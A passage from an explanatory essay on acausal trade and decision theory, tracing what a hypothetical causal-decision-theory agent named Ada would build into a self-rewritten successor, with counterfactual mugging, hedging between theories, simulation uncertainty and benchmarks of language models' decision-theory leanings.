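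Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how far our influence could extend. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today can only reach galaxies that are now less than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls this region the affectable universe. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years in every direction, so we can see much that we can never affect.

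The affectable universe has about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, compared with 400 billion in the observable universe. *A Map of the Universe*, an older paper, similarly estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, a little over 3% of the 6 × 10²² in the observable universe.

Both estimates assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. It does in the most widely accepted cosmological model, which Ord uses, but he warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the acceleration does not last, these limits might not apply, and Ada's rewrite could affect things much further away.

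Even so, the observable universe is probably a small part of the whole. Cosmologists generally believe that similar galaxies continue beyond it, perhaps forever. If the universe is infinite and has similar inhabitants throughout, the proportion of them that Ada can affect is zero. This vast population of unobservable agents is much of what makes Oesterheld's argument strong, but a CDT agent can believe they all exist and still find no reason to trade with them.

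The 20 billion galaxies within range are an upper limit on how many could hold partners for Ada's successor, because a partner also has to inspect the successor's code. If that required a probe travelling at 10% of the speed of light, Ada could reach only about 20 million galaxies. Even if all messages travelled at the speed of light, she could hear whether a partner had kept its side of the bargain only if it was within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region of about 2 billion galaxies. She doesn't need a reply if she values gardens wherever they are and trusts her forecast of the partner.

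Partners from further away might eventually meet Ada's successor. Ord calculates that two civilisations can eventually affect some of the same places if they are now less than 33 billion light years apart. Ships from one could meet a signal or ships from the other, even though neither could ever affect the other's home galaxy. If the travellers inspected Ada's successor, they could trade with it using whatever resources they controlled from then on. People who stayed at home would never learn what the successor was like, so their decisions would not depend on the rewrite.

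About three galaxies leave the affectable universe every year. If Ada delays her rewrite by a century, news of it will never reach about 300 galaxies that it could otherwise have reached.

### Deals that continue after contact is lost

Son-of-CDT can trade acausally across enormous distances if the partner learns about the rewrite in time. Suppose a galaxy is 100 million light years inside the edge of the affectable universe. Ada installs her successor today and broadcasts its code. A rough calculation from Ord's figures suggests the broadcast will arrive in nearly 90 billion years. Anything the successor sends more than about 100 million years from now will never arrive.

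The code commits the successor to building 100 libraries in a billion years' time. By the time someone in the distant galaxy reads the code, the libraries should have been standing for many billions of years, but their light will never reach that galaxy. The reader predicts that the successor built them, and therefore plants 100 gardens. Ada's successor will never see the gardens or hear from the reader.

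An ordinary CDT agent would not build the libraries, because building them could no longer affect the distant galaxy. Ada's successor does build them. Ada chose it expecting that a successor that would keep the bargain would lead to 100 more gardens. This is still acausal trade, since neither agent can affect the other by the time the libraries are due. The trade is possible only because the rewrite caused the broadcast.

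As in the program games, the reader must also be able to tell that Ada's successor actually runs the broadcast code. Otherwise Ada would broadcast a trader's code and leave the clause out of her successor.

Oesterheld identifies another possibility, which depends on Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, the universe constantly splits into branches that no longer noticeably interact, so new near-copies of every agent appear all the time. A CDT agent can affect copies that appear after it makes a commitment, so Oesterheld thinks it would commit to cooperating with a large number of them. He calls this a weaker version of his proposal.

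The same applies to other people in those branches. Suppose that Ben reads the new code at 8am and the universe splits at 9am. In one branch, Ada's successor can build 100 libraries by giving up a garden. In the other, Ben can plant 100 gardens by giving up a library, and he will do so if he expects the successor in the first branch to build the libraries. Nothing can pass between the branches, but Ben's expectation depends on the code he read before they separated. If Ada cares about gardens in both branches, she has a causal reason to include the clause. She has no such reason to help people in a branch that separated at 6am, because nothing there depends on her 7am rewrite.

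### How abstainers affect other traders

A successor that refuses to trade can make trading less worthwhile for others, since agents who can't observe their partners must allow for the possibility that their partners don't trade. Suppose that two distant traders can each produce x units of what the other values by giving up x²/2 units of what they value themselves, so each additional unit requires giving up more than the last. If both are certain that the other trades, each should produce 1 unit. Each then gives up half a unit and receives one, for a net gain of half a unit.

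If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to be a trader, each stops at x = 0.5, because producing another unit would take more than the half unit it can expect in return. Each gives up 0.125 for an expected return of 0.25, so the expected gain is 0.125, three quarters less than if both were certain that the other trades. In general, if the probability that a partner trades is q, the expected gain is q²/2. At q = 10%, it is only 1% of what it would be if everyone traded.

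The loss is greater than the proportion of abstainers because there are fewer traders and each offers less. This depends on costs that rise with the amount produced. In the case of the 100 gardens, a trader who expects every other trader to make the same decision gains 100q − 1. If half of the potential partners abstain, that gain falls from 99 to 49, roughly in proportion. Trade stops only when q is below 1%.

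Traders also lose less if they know who the abstainers are, because they can then focus on each other and lose only their dealings with the abstainers. But when a single project, such as a library with a large garden, can benefit many traders at once, having fewer traders makes each project less valuable. The remaining traders then have a reason to contribute less, even if they can identify each other perfectly.

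Design choices other than starting from CDT can also keep an agent from trading acausally. *Acausal trade barriers* describes agents that stop trading because they value only what they themselves add to the world.

How much damage abstainers do depends on how many advanced agents started out as CDT agents, which nobody knows. A trader who assumed CDT agents would all become traders should lower q when she learns that they wouldn't. She would then offer less to partners she can't identify, even though none of those partners had changed. Ada doesn't count this against leaving out the clause, because what she installs has no effect on any distant trader's estimate of q. An LDT agent in her position would worry that if she abstained, many agents who reason as she does would abstain too.

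### Would all advanced agents become acausal traders?

The success of acausal traders doesn't imply that every sufficiently advanced agent would eventually become one. Researchers who study advanced AI call a subgoal instrumentally convergent if it is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Money and computing power are common examples. Acausal trade as a whole isn't instrumentally convergent for a CDT agent. A CDT agent with almost any goal would want to be able to make acausal deals that begin with its rewrite, but not deals with partners whose decisions are independent of the rewrite.

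An agent can understand LDT without adopting it. Ada can work out exactly what an LDT agent would do and still calculate that installing one would leave her with one fewer garden. This weakens one argument for expecting wider convergence, which is that a very intelligent agent would understand LDT better than its inventors do.

More evidence wouldn't change the causal decision theorist's mind either. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's observation that rival decision theories can agree about everything that actually happens but disagree about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. If someone makes money by cooperating with an exact copy of herself, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have made more by defecting. No experiment can show what the copy would have done if she had defected. A more intelligent CDT agent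 might still find a philosophical argument that persuaded it to give up CDT, but it would not get one from calculating V(s).

Local competition doesn't favour agents that trade with partners beyond their reach over agents that abstain. Traders receive help that abstainers may not, but it arrives in distant regions, not where they compete. Suppose a trader and an abstainer share a region in which each could grow by 3% a year, and the trader gives up a tenth of its growth to serve distant values. After 1,000 years, the abstainer will be about 18 times as large. The trader could avoid falling behind by serving distant values only after the competition was over, but then it would merely match the abstainer. Local competition may favour agents that can trade with neighbours who read their code, but son-of-CDT can do that too.

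Distant traders might still advance each other's goals enough that those goals did better across the universe. This would make traders more successful on average, even if none of them gained anything locally. Ada could accept this and still leave out the clause, since she believes distant traders would do just as much for her goals if she didn't trade.

A superintelligent agent would probably take other universes and quantum branches seriously, but that wouldn't by itself make it a trader. Ada can include every garden in every universe in her utility function. Believing in those places and caring about them doesn't give her any more influence over them, so V(s) still holds fixed everything that the rewrite can't affect.

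How an advanced agent ends up making decisions therefore depends a great deal on how it starts out. An agent that starts with LDT has no reason by its own standards to become son-of-CDT, because it would then refuse trades that it now considers profitable. An EDT agent that doesn't know its partners' choices will regard the clause as good news and include it. An AI that learned to make decisions in training might start with a mixture of these tendencies, and we couldn't use the argument about Ada to predict which would prevail.

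Oesterheld doesn't assume that an AI will cooperate in the way he describes just because it is intelligent. He considers giving an AI the traders' combined values directly, but sees advantages in letting it discover the compromise for itself. It might correct its programmers' mistakes, and it could stop using resources on the compromise if it found out that nobody else existed. He thinks the main requirement is that the AI reason according to the right decision theory. Programmers might achieve this through the system's design, without writing the theory into it as an explicit rule.

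The AI would also need to be able to infer that unobservable universes exist, think of trading with their inhabitants and care about what happens there. Oesterheld expects programmers to find these harder to influence than the AI's decision theory. Together with his discussion of self-modification, this implies that an AI that started with CDT would not arrive at his proposal by rewriting itself. The programmers would have to start it with a different decision theory, or it would have to abandon CDT for some reason other than the expected effects of doing so.

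Even if every advanced agent used an updateless form of LDT, they wouldn't necessarily all trade. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes acausal trade as a way to extend coordination between agents in different places, times or possibilities. Updateless reasoning is good at exploiting existing coordination, but it doesn't create coordination between agents who had never thought about each other. They would still need some reason to expect their decisions to be linked, and some idea of what the others want. Oesterheld doubts that the correlation between agents is often as close as in thought experiments about copies. Distant trade doesn't require such a close correlation, since a link of just over 1% would justify giving up one garden for the prospect of 100. Ada still refuses, because her calculation depends on the effects of her rewrite, which doesn't change the prospect of those 100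 gardens.

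## Bargains made before the agent learns how a coin fell

Ada also cannot affect the person she would have been if a coin had landed the other way. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a bargain with such a person. Omega, the honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again, and Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically every quantum branch, so she receives the $10,000 in almost none of them.

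A CDT agent refuses, because paying would cost her $100 and cause nothing good. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows how the coin landed. But before the toss, being an agent who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Nesov points out that someone who had known about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. The reference entry *Updateless decision theory* therefore calls both CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent in this problem.

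*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game without Omega. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50¢ on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25¢ every time. A policy of hiding low cards therefore costs her 25¢ when the card is low and saves her 75¢ when it is high.

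### What Ada knows at the rewrite

Suppose Ada expects Omega to play this game with her successor. Let h be her probability, at the moment of the rewrite, that the coin lands heads. Let c₁ be the probability that Omega would hand over the $10,000 on heads if she installed a successor that pays on tails, and c₂ the probability that it would do so if she installed one that refuses. Then

V(payer) − V(refuser) = h(c₁ − c₂) × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100.

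If Ada doesn't know the result and Omega will read the new code perfectly, h is 0.5 and c₁ − c₂ is 1, so installing a payer gains her $4,950 on average. If she doesn't know the result but Omega relies on a scan made before the rewrite, c₁ and c₂ are equal. She then gets the same amount on heads either way, but a payer gives away $100 on tails, so installing one costs her $50 on average. If she knows that the coin landed tails, h is 0 and installing a payer costs her $100.

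Son-of-CDT therefore keeps a bargain only if the other side's conduct is causally downstream of the rewrite and depends on what Ada installed. It is also updateless only about things she didn't know at the time of the rewrite. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes this second limit as becoming updateless "with respect to the prior you have at the time of the modification".

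The coin can be tossed before the rewrite, because the first limit concerns causes and the second concerns knowledge. If Omega tossed it at 5am and Ada hasn't heard the result by 7am, she still gains an expected $4,950 by installing a payer for Omega to read at 8am. Even if she is 99% confident of tails (h = 1%), a payer is worth $1 more in expectation than a refuser.

She may also want to avoid learning how the coin fell before she rewrites herself. Suppose she could look just before the rewrite. Nesov's Omega forecasts what would actually have happened on tails. If she looks and sees tails, she installs a refuser and gets $0. If she sees heads, Omega works out that she would have installed a refuser on tails, so it gives her nothing. She should therefore pay up to $4,950 to stay ignorant until the rewrite is complete. If a cruder Omega only ran her successor's code on a false report of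 tails, she would have a reason to look, because she could install a payer on heads and a refuser on tails, for an average of $5,000.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, help to explain why there are two limits. They write the value of an act d for a CDT agent, and of a decision rule d̃ for a functional decision theorist, as

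CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Here E is an expected value, U is the agent's utility, Obs is what she has observed, and a decision rule says what to do after each possible observation. The second expression leaves out her observations, which makes functional decision theory updateless. It also treats D̃ as a logical variable, so changing it changes every copy of the algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues show that these are separate features. An updateless version of CDT takes one box when both boxes are transparent, but cooperating with a twin also requires the logical notion of cause. V(s) evaluates whole decision rules, as FDT does, but it uses physical causes and accounts for everything Ada has observed by 7am.

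The table shows what four kinds of agent do when Omega asks for the $100. An updateless agent here is one that evaluates its options as it would have before the toss, even if it already knows the result.

| Agent | Result unknown at the rewrite, Omega reads the new code | Result unknown at the rewrite, Omega uses an old scan | Tails already known at the rewrite, Omega reads the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
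| Son-of-CDT | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Successor chosen by an EDT agent | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT agent | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless LDT agent | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The 2023 forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) explains the difference between the first two rows. As in Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent treats its own rewrite as evidence about an earlier prediction.

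Ada's choice also depends on whom she expects to meet. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose Ada will meet one of the two, and either would read her successor's code. A payer gains $4,950 on average if she meets Omega, and a refuser gains $10,000 if she meets No-mega. She should install a payer if No-mega is less than about 33% likely.

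*Embedded Agency* raises the more general difficulty that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Ada may have no opinion at 7am about games she has never imagined. She could tell her successor to do what she would have wanted if she had thought of them, but the successor would have to guess what probabilities she would have used.

### Sums instead of coins

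The uncertain fact can also be mathematical. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent was one who would have paid on even. If Ada hasn't worked out the digit by 7am and thinks odd and even equally likely, her calculation is the same as before.

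The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI in almost this position. The AI can't work out the millionth digit of pi, but it can write a program that will have enough computing power to do so, and it has to decide whether that program should pay if Omega asks. This is equivalent to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The post concludes that reflective consistency seems to require paying even when the answer has become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and leaves open whether this can be avoided. Ada's successor partly avoids it, because it pays unless Ada had done the sum by 7am.

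These cases make c₁ and c₂ harder to estimate. With a coin, Omega can run the successor's code on the report "tails" and see what it does. It's less clear what the successor would do if an odd digit were even. Nesov suggests replacing the part of the program that calculates the digit with the opposite answer. A commenter replies that the result would depend on arbitrary details of the replacement, though there is a definite answer if Omega only asks what the agent would do if told the digit was even.

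Armstrong doubts that momentary uncertainty about arithmetic is a reason to pay in a counterfactual mugging. In *Acausal trade: universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late* (2017), he replaces "the coin was tails" with "17 × 19 = 323", which an agent might briefly be unsure about. He thinks she should check the product rather than commit to paying while she is unsure. He says the same about facts she could remember after a little thought, such as details from a favourite book. And if she first thinks about counterfactual mugging when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, he sees no reason for her to ignore what she has just learned.

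He is right about someone whom Omega has already asked for money. Omega is honest and asks only if the product is 323, so she can infer from the request that she would lose by paying. But suppose that at 7am Ada really gave even odds on the product, had received no request, and expected Omega to read her new code and work out how she came to install it. By her own calculation, she should then install code that pays before she works out the product, for the same reason that she should avoid looking at the coin.

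### Deals among agents who might have existed

Armstrong mainly criticizes a much larger bargain. Some people suggest that agents should follow an ideal agreement among all possible agents, with each agent's values weighted by how likely that agent was to exist. An agent who followed it would ignore the fact that she exists and most of the others don't. Armstrong argues that the case for this agreement is quite different from the case for paying Omega, even though one looks like a natural extension of the other.

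Armstrong agrees that any reasonable agent would modify herself to pay the counterfactual mugger if she had the chance early enough. The $100 is like an insurance premium, and she buys the insurance before she knows how the coin lands. But nobody can modify herself before she exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was a 50% chance you would have been born with radically different values, which you now consider stupid. He argues that you can't profit by serving those values, because insurance against never existing "always arrives too late".

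Suppose that, before anyone built Ada, a coin toss decided whether the new machine would want gardens or libraries, and the result was gardens. Omega now asks her to give up one garden and build 100 libraries, because the other machine would have given up one library and planted 100 gardens if the coin had landed the other way. Ada has known that she wants gardens for as long as she has been able to choose anything, so whenever she could accept the deal, she expects to lose one garden and gain nothing. This is true even in her first millisecond, so rewriting herself then wouldn't help.

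The case differs from one that Meacham describes, in which Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent gains nothing there by binding herself, while an EDT agent takes one box. But an EDT agent would turn down the deal about libraries, since she already knows which machine exists.

Armstrong accepts that there are exceptions. Joining the universal agreement could be profitable if many agents had committed to following and enforcing it. Ada would then follow it for ordinary causal reasons, provided the enforcers' treatment of her depended on what she installed. If simulations of both machines had run before either machine existed, the simulations could have profited from a deal. An agent who wasn't sure whether she was a simulation might also have a reason to accept.

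Modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist, is another exception. Armstrong thinks that if it were true, and we cared about what happened in worlds where we had never existed, we would want to make these deals. He considers this ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical distinction between other worlds and causally disconnected parts of our own. Ada would still decline, as she does when trading with distant regions, because her rewrite has no effect on those worlds.

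### Paying without having agreed

Many people think that a rational agent should pay Omega even if she first hears about the game after the coin has landed. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that if Omega had told you that you missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when Omega asks. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed and that paying now doesn't improve anyone's chance of receiving $10,000.

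The same discussion gives a more ordinary example, in which a lottery has only two tickets left, each costing $100, and one of them wins $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But other commenters point out that you will still live near Bob and want similar favours from him in future, so paying may benefit you through its ordinary causal effects.

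The argument for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Always paying gains her $9,900 on either result, while always refusing gains her nothing. An agent who looks only at the effects of her present choice still refuses, because the $10,000 depends on what she would have done on the other result, but she can't say that refusing was the better policy for the result that occurred.

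In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the idea that an agent's earlier point of view should decide what she does later. He treats a person before and after she learns something as two decision-makers who share values but may need to coordinate, as separate people do. The earlier one should bind the later one if she can, but intending to pay isn't binding. If the later one is still free to choose, she has no reason to accept a loss that she knows will achieve nothing. DiGiovanni argues that telling her to choose the best policy instead of the best act assumes what it is supposed to prove, because paying is the best policy only from the point of view of someone who doesn't know the result.

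Ada can accept all of this and still install a payer at 7am, because her rewrite binds her successor. DiGiovanni's objection is much more damaging to deals made before an agent exists, because no earlier self could have bound the agent. He makes a related complaint about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists. He observes that people have used updatelessness to justify particular views in that field even when no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the later one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes the matter as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as a question of decision theory. That might explain why someone should pay Omega after a coin toss, but Ada has no past self who wanted her to build libraries.

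Profit gives her no reason to keep such a bargain, so its defenders need a different reason. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers an agent who intrinsically cares about what happens in worlds that didn't come about. This could motivate an EDT or LDT agent who had known the result all along, if she thought her choice was linked to what happened in those worlds. It wouldn't motivate a CDT agent, because her choice doesn't cause anything there. It also works poorly for bargains about sums, because the agent would have to care about worlds in which arithmetic was different, and the post's author considers such preferences nonsensical.

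Defenders could instead make it a basic principle that a rational agent chooses from a point of view that excludes what she knows, including the fact that she exists. They would then have to say what probabilities belong to that point of view. If only gardens count, the deal about libraries looks worthwhile before the toss as long as the chance of building the library machine was more than about 1%. Ada might lower her estimate of that chance if she learned that her builders had never seriously considered a library machine, but that would be updating, which this principle rules out.

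## A causal reasoner who doubts its theory or its location

So far Ada has been certain that causal decision theory is correct and that she is the real Ada, not a simulation inside somebody's forecast. If she becomes unsure of either, she may install a successor that trades with partners her rewrite can't affect.

### Hedging between decision theories

Suppose Ada is altruistic, and is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that she should usually do what EDT recommends. They think she should hedge, weighing what is at stake under each theory as well as how likely it is to be right.

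Let p be her credence in a theory that counts acausal gains, B the acausal benefit of a trade on that theory, and c what the trade costs her on either theory. If CDT is right, trading changes her payoff by −c. If the other theory is right, it changes it by B − c. Weighting the two by her credences gives

(1 − p) × (−c) + p × (B − c) = pB − c,

so hedging favours the trade when pB is greater than c.

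Suppose again that including the clause about building libraries for a distant partner raises Ada's probability of getting 100 gardens in return by two percentage points. Then B is 2 gardens and c is 1. With p at 1%, pB is only 0.02, so she leaves the clause out. If there are more such partners, and her choice is equally good evidence about each of them, she breaks even at 50. With 10,000 partners, B is 20,000 and pB is 200, so she includes the clause.

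MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B. Under EDT, taking only box B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life. At 1% credence in EDT, the 8.8-life difference isn't large enough to justify taking only box B. It would have to be 11.25 times as large.

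Similar agents can make up the difference by raising the stakes for EDT. Suppose the agent's choice to take one box raises the probability that each similar agent does the same by one percentage point. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 similar agents would then be enough. They consider this a modest number, since by one estimate they cite, the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. The similar agents don't raise the stakes for CDT, because the agent's choice has no causal effect on what they do.

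She doesn't need to be sure that these agents exist. Oesterheld points out that someone who assigns only a 50% chance to a universe full of civilisations should still mostly plan for that universe, because her decisions matter so much more there. If Ada thinks there is a 10% chance that the 10,000 partners exist and a 90% chance that there are none, pB is still 20 gardens. But the argument depends on what she values. Someone who cares about average welfare might have far more influence in a small universe, and could plan mostly for that one instead.

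Altruism matters for a similar reason. If Ada cared only about gardens on her own island, gardens elsewhere would add nothing to B. The table shows how confident in EDT she would have to be for hedging to change what she installs, in cases where the other side relies entirely on her old code or can't observe her.

| What Ada's successor would do | Cost (c) | Acausal benefit on EDT (B) | Credence in EDT required |
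|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box after an early scan | $1,000 | $980,000 | 0.1% |
| Cooperate with the 6am twin's successor | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Refuse an old-code blackmailer whom she is sure would otherwise threaten her | $50 million | $150 million | 33% |
| Trade with one distant partner | 1 garden | 2 gardens | 50% |
| Trade with 10,000 distant partners | 1 garden | 20,000 gardens | 0.005% |

A slight doubt about CDT is therefore enough to make Ada one-box in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't protect her from the blackmailer. It affects her decisions most in distant trade, which CDT ruled out most firmly.

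### Why hedge at all?

MacAskill and colleagues use a case to answer the objection that Ada should do what the correct decision theory recommends, whatever her doubts. Box A is empty, and everyone knows it. Box B holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. According to CDT, taking only box B and taking both boxes are equally good, while according to EDT, taking only box B is better by $980,000. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT risks nothing by taking only box B, so it seems obvious that she should. But if CDT is correct, the objector can't explain why she should, because the correct theory ranks the two options equally.

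They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is right. It costs $5, and the agent must read it before deciding about the medicine. Not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake. Yet the purchase is a waste of $5 according to each theory taken alone, because an agent who already followed that theory would make the same choice without the book.

These cases suggest that doubt should affect Ada's choices, but they don't settle how much. She needs a rule for weighing the theories, but she may doubt that rule too, and then the rule for weighing rules. One candidate is to follow the theory she finds most likely and ignore the rest. If she gave that rule enough weight, she would never hedge. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress of rules a major challenge and assume it can be solved.

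### Comparing the stakes

Hedging also requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory. This is difficult in ethics, because we don't know how many units of a utilitarian's good equal one broken promise. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier in decision theory. CDT and EDT can agree about how good each outcome is, because they differ only in the probabilities they use to weight outcomes. Ada values a garden equally whichever theory is right, so she can compare losing one garden on CDT with gaining thousands on EDT.

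A critic could reply that this scale is biased toward EDT, because EDT will win whenever enough people are involved. The paper answers with a case where the same scale lowers the stakes for EDT. Box A holds $10,000 for charity, and box B holds $20,000 for charity if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind. She can take both boxes or only box B. Taking both gains $10,000 according to CDT, and taking only box B gains $9,600 according to EDT. Now add an evil twin who always makes the same choice, with half the money at stake, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The gain according to EDT falls to $4,800, while the gain according to CDT stays the same.

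So EDT doesn't win automatically. But "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that such cases are probably rare, because anyone whose choices are linked to one other person's is probably linked to many people's, and it would be a coincidence if their effects nearly cancelled. It argues the same about agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they greatly outnumbered the similar ones, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes for EDT would again be higher.

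### Tiny credences and infinite worlds

A theory Ada almost completely rejects could still end up determining her decisions, and the evil twin doesn't remove this worry. With a credence of one in a billion in EDT, she would include the clause if she expected more than 500 million partners like those above. She could try to escape by giving EDT zero credence, perhaps because it recommends paying in Evidential Blackmail. But the wager works equally well with functional decision theory, which recommends refusing to pay there, so she would have to give that theory zero credence too.

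If the universe is infinite, any credence above zero is enough. MacAskill and colleagues present this as a strength, since the argument no longer depends on exactly how Ada compares the stakes or how cautious she is about hedging. But their original case for hedging concerned theories whose credences "aren't very different". Someone could reasonably accept hedging at a credence of 10% but reject it at one in a billion, and MacAskill and colleagues offer no separate argument against that position.

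An infinite number of similar agents would also create a problem for the calculation. Whether each agent saves ten lives or one, the total is infinite, so EDT seems to give no reason to prefer either act. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a principle from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, under which one act is better than another if it has higher expected value in every sufficiently large region centred on the agent. As the region around Ada grows, the cost under CDT stays at one garden while the benefit under EDT keeps rising, so beyond some size pB always exceeds c.

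Under that principle, the verdict can reverse if we move the same people around so that those whom opposite-minded agents save are closer to the centre. This is awkward, because the move leaves nobody better or worse off. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that, given some plausible assumptions, any view that avoids this result must leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager. Oesterheld expects a solution to the problems of infinity to preserve most of what we would conclude about a finite universe.

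### Would a CDT agent start hedging?

When Ada hedges, she isn't choosing by CDT alone. She adds V(s) to a second quantity, which in distant trade is much larger than V(s). A program that ranks its options by V(s) alone might consider EDT 40% likely to be right, but that credence wouldn't affect what it installs.

Such a program also wouldn't turn itself into a hedger for the sake of distant trade. A hedging successor would include the clause, which by the causal calculation loses one garden and gains nothing. So Ada must already be disposed to hedge at 7am. This is plausible for people, who rarely follow a single formula. Oesterheld notes that even ardent defenders of CDT probably give some weight to the alternatives, and that they should then give some weight to cooperating with distant agents.

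In the main text of that discussion, section 6.8 of his paper, he addresses readers who have no such doubts and offers the weaker version of his proposal, based on quantum branches. He adds the agent's own later selves to the copies in future branches. He says it is causally beneficial to commit the person one will be tomorrow, and the person one will be in 30 years, to cooperate.

A pure causal decision theorist does make the choice here, because all these copies and later selves inherit the code that Ada installs at 7am. The arrangement still excludes the strangers discussed in the rest of Oesterheld's paper.

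### Being inside the forecast

Doubt about her location can lead Ada to include some of those strangers even if she has no doubt about CDT. Suppose a predictor makes its 6am forecast by running Ada's code through a simulated morning that includes the rewrite. The simulated Ada has the same memories as the real one and seems to be looking at the same clock, so at 7am Ada can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

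Let s be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares only about the money that the real successor takes home. If she is the simulation, installing a one-boxer causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. On average, installing a one-boxer gains her

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive once s exceeds about 0.1%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, she expects to gain $499,500. The same reasoning applies to a distant partner who simulates her before deciding whether to plant 100 gardens. The clause is then worth 100s − (1 − s) gardens, so she includes it if s is above about 1%.

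Ada is still following pure CDT here, because she counts only what her rewrite causes. If she is the simulation, that includes the partner's decision. She differs from the Ada of earlier sections only in what she believes about where she is. She may not even need to rewrite herself, since an ordinary CDT agent facing the boxes could take just one for the same reason.

Three conditions have to hold. First, the forecast must come from a simulation detailed enough that Ada could suspect she is in it. A predictor that proves a theorem about her code, or a civilisation that works out from biology what species like ours tend to build, may forecast her perfectly without creating anyone she could be. Second, the simulation must include the decision she is now making. If the predictor simulates only the successor at 9am, Ada knows at 7am that she is real. Third, she must care about what happens outside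 the simulation, because a simulated agent who wanted only the simulated money in front of her would take both boxes.

She also needs some way of choosing s, and philosophers disagree about how. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" think she should stay at one half. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs about location under which CDT agrees with the policy that looked best in advance. They study models in which the world runs simulations of the agent, as well as a generalisation of thirding that doesn't rely on simulations. For each approach they prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT permits include the best one, though this doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will always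 find it.

### Measuring the leanings of language models

Ada starts with a decision theory that somebody wrote down. Developers don't give language models a written decision theory, so researchers have questioned the models to try to find out which one they follow. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Their main result, according to the informal early-2026 post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, was that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour taking one box. Models that did better on general tests of ability were also more likely to favour it.

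The current version of the set is DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no objectively correct answers. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the reasoning questions correctly. Misunderstanding therefore probably no longer explains most of what the best models say about these problems.

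Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes. "More favourable to EDT" can mislead, because EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer to many of these questions. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* went through the questions on which that model didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, the commenter thought that functional decision theory agreed with EDT, so a preference for functional decision theory couldn't explain the model's answers. Only two were questions on which ordinary EDT gave a different answer from both its updateless version and functional decision theory.

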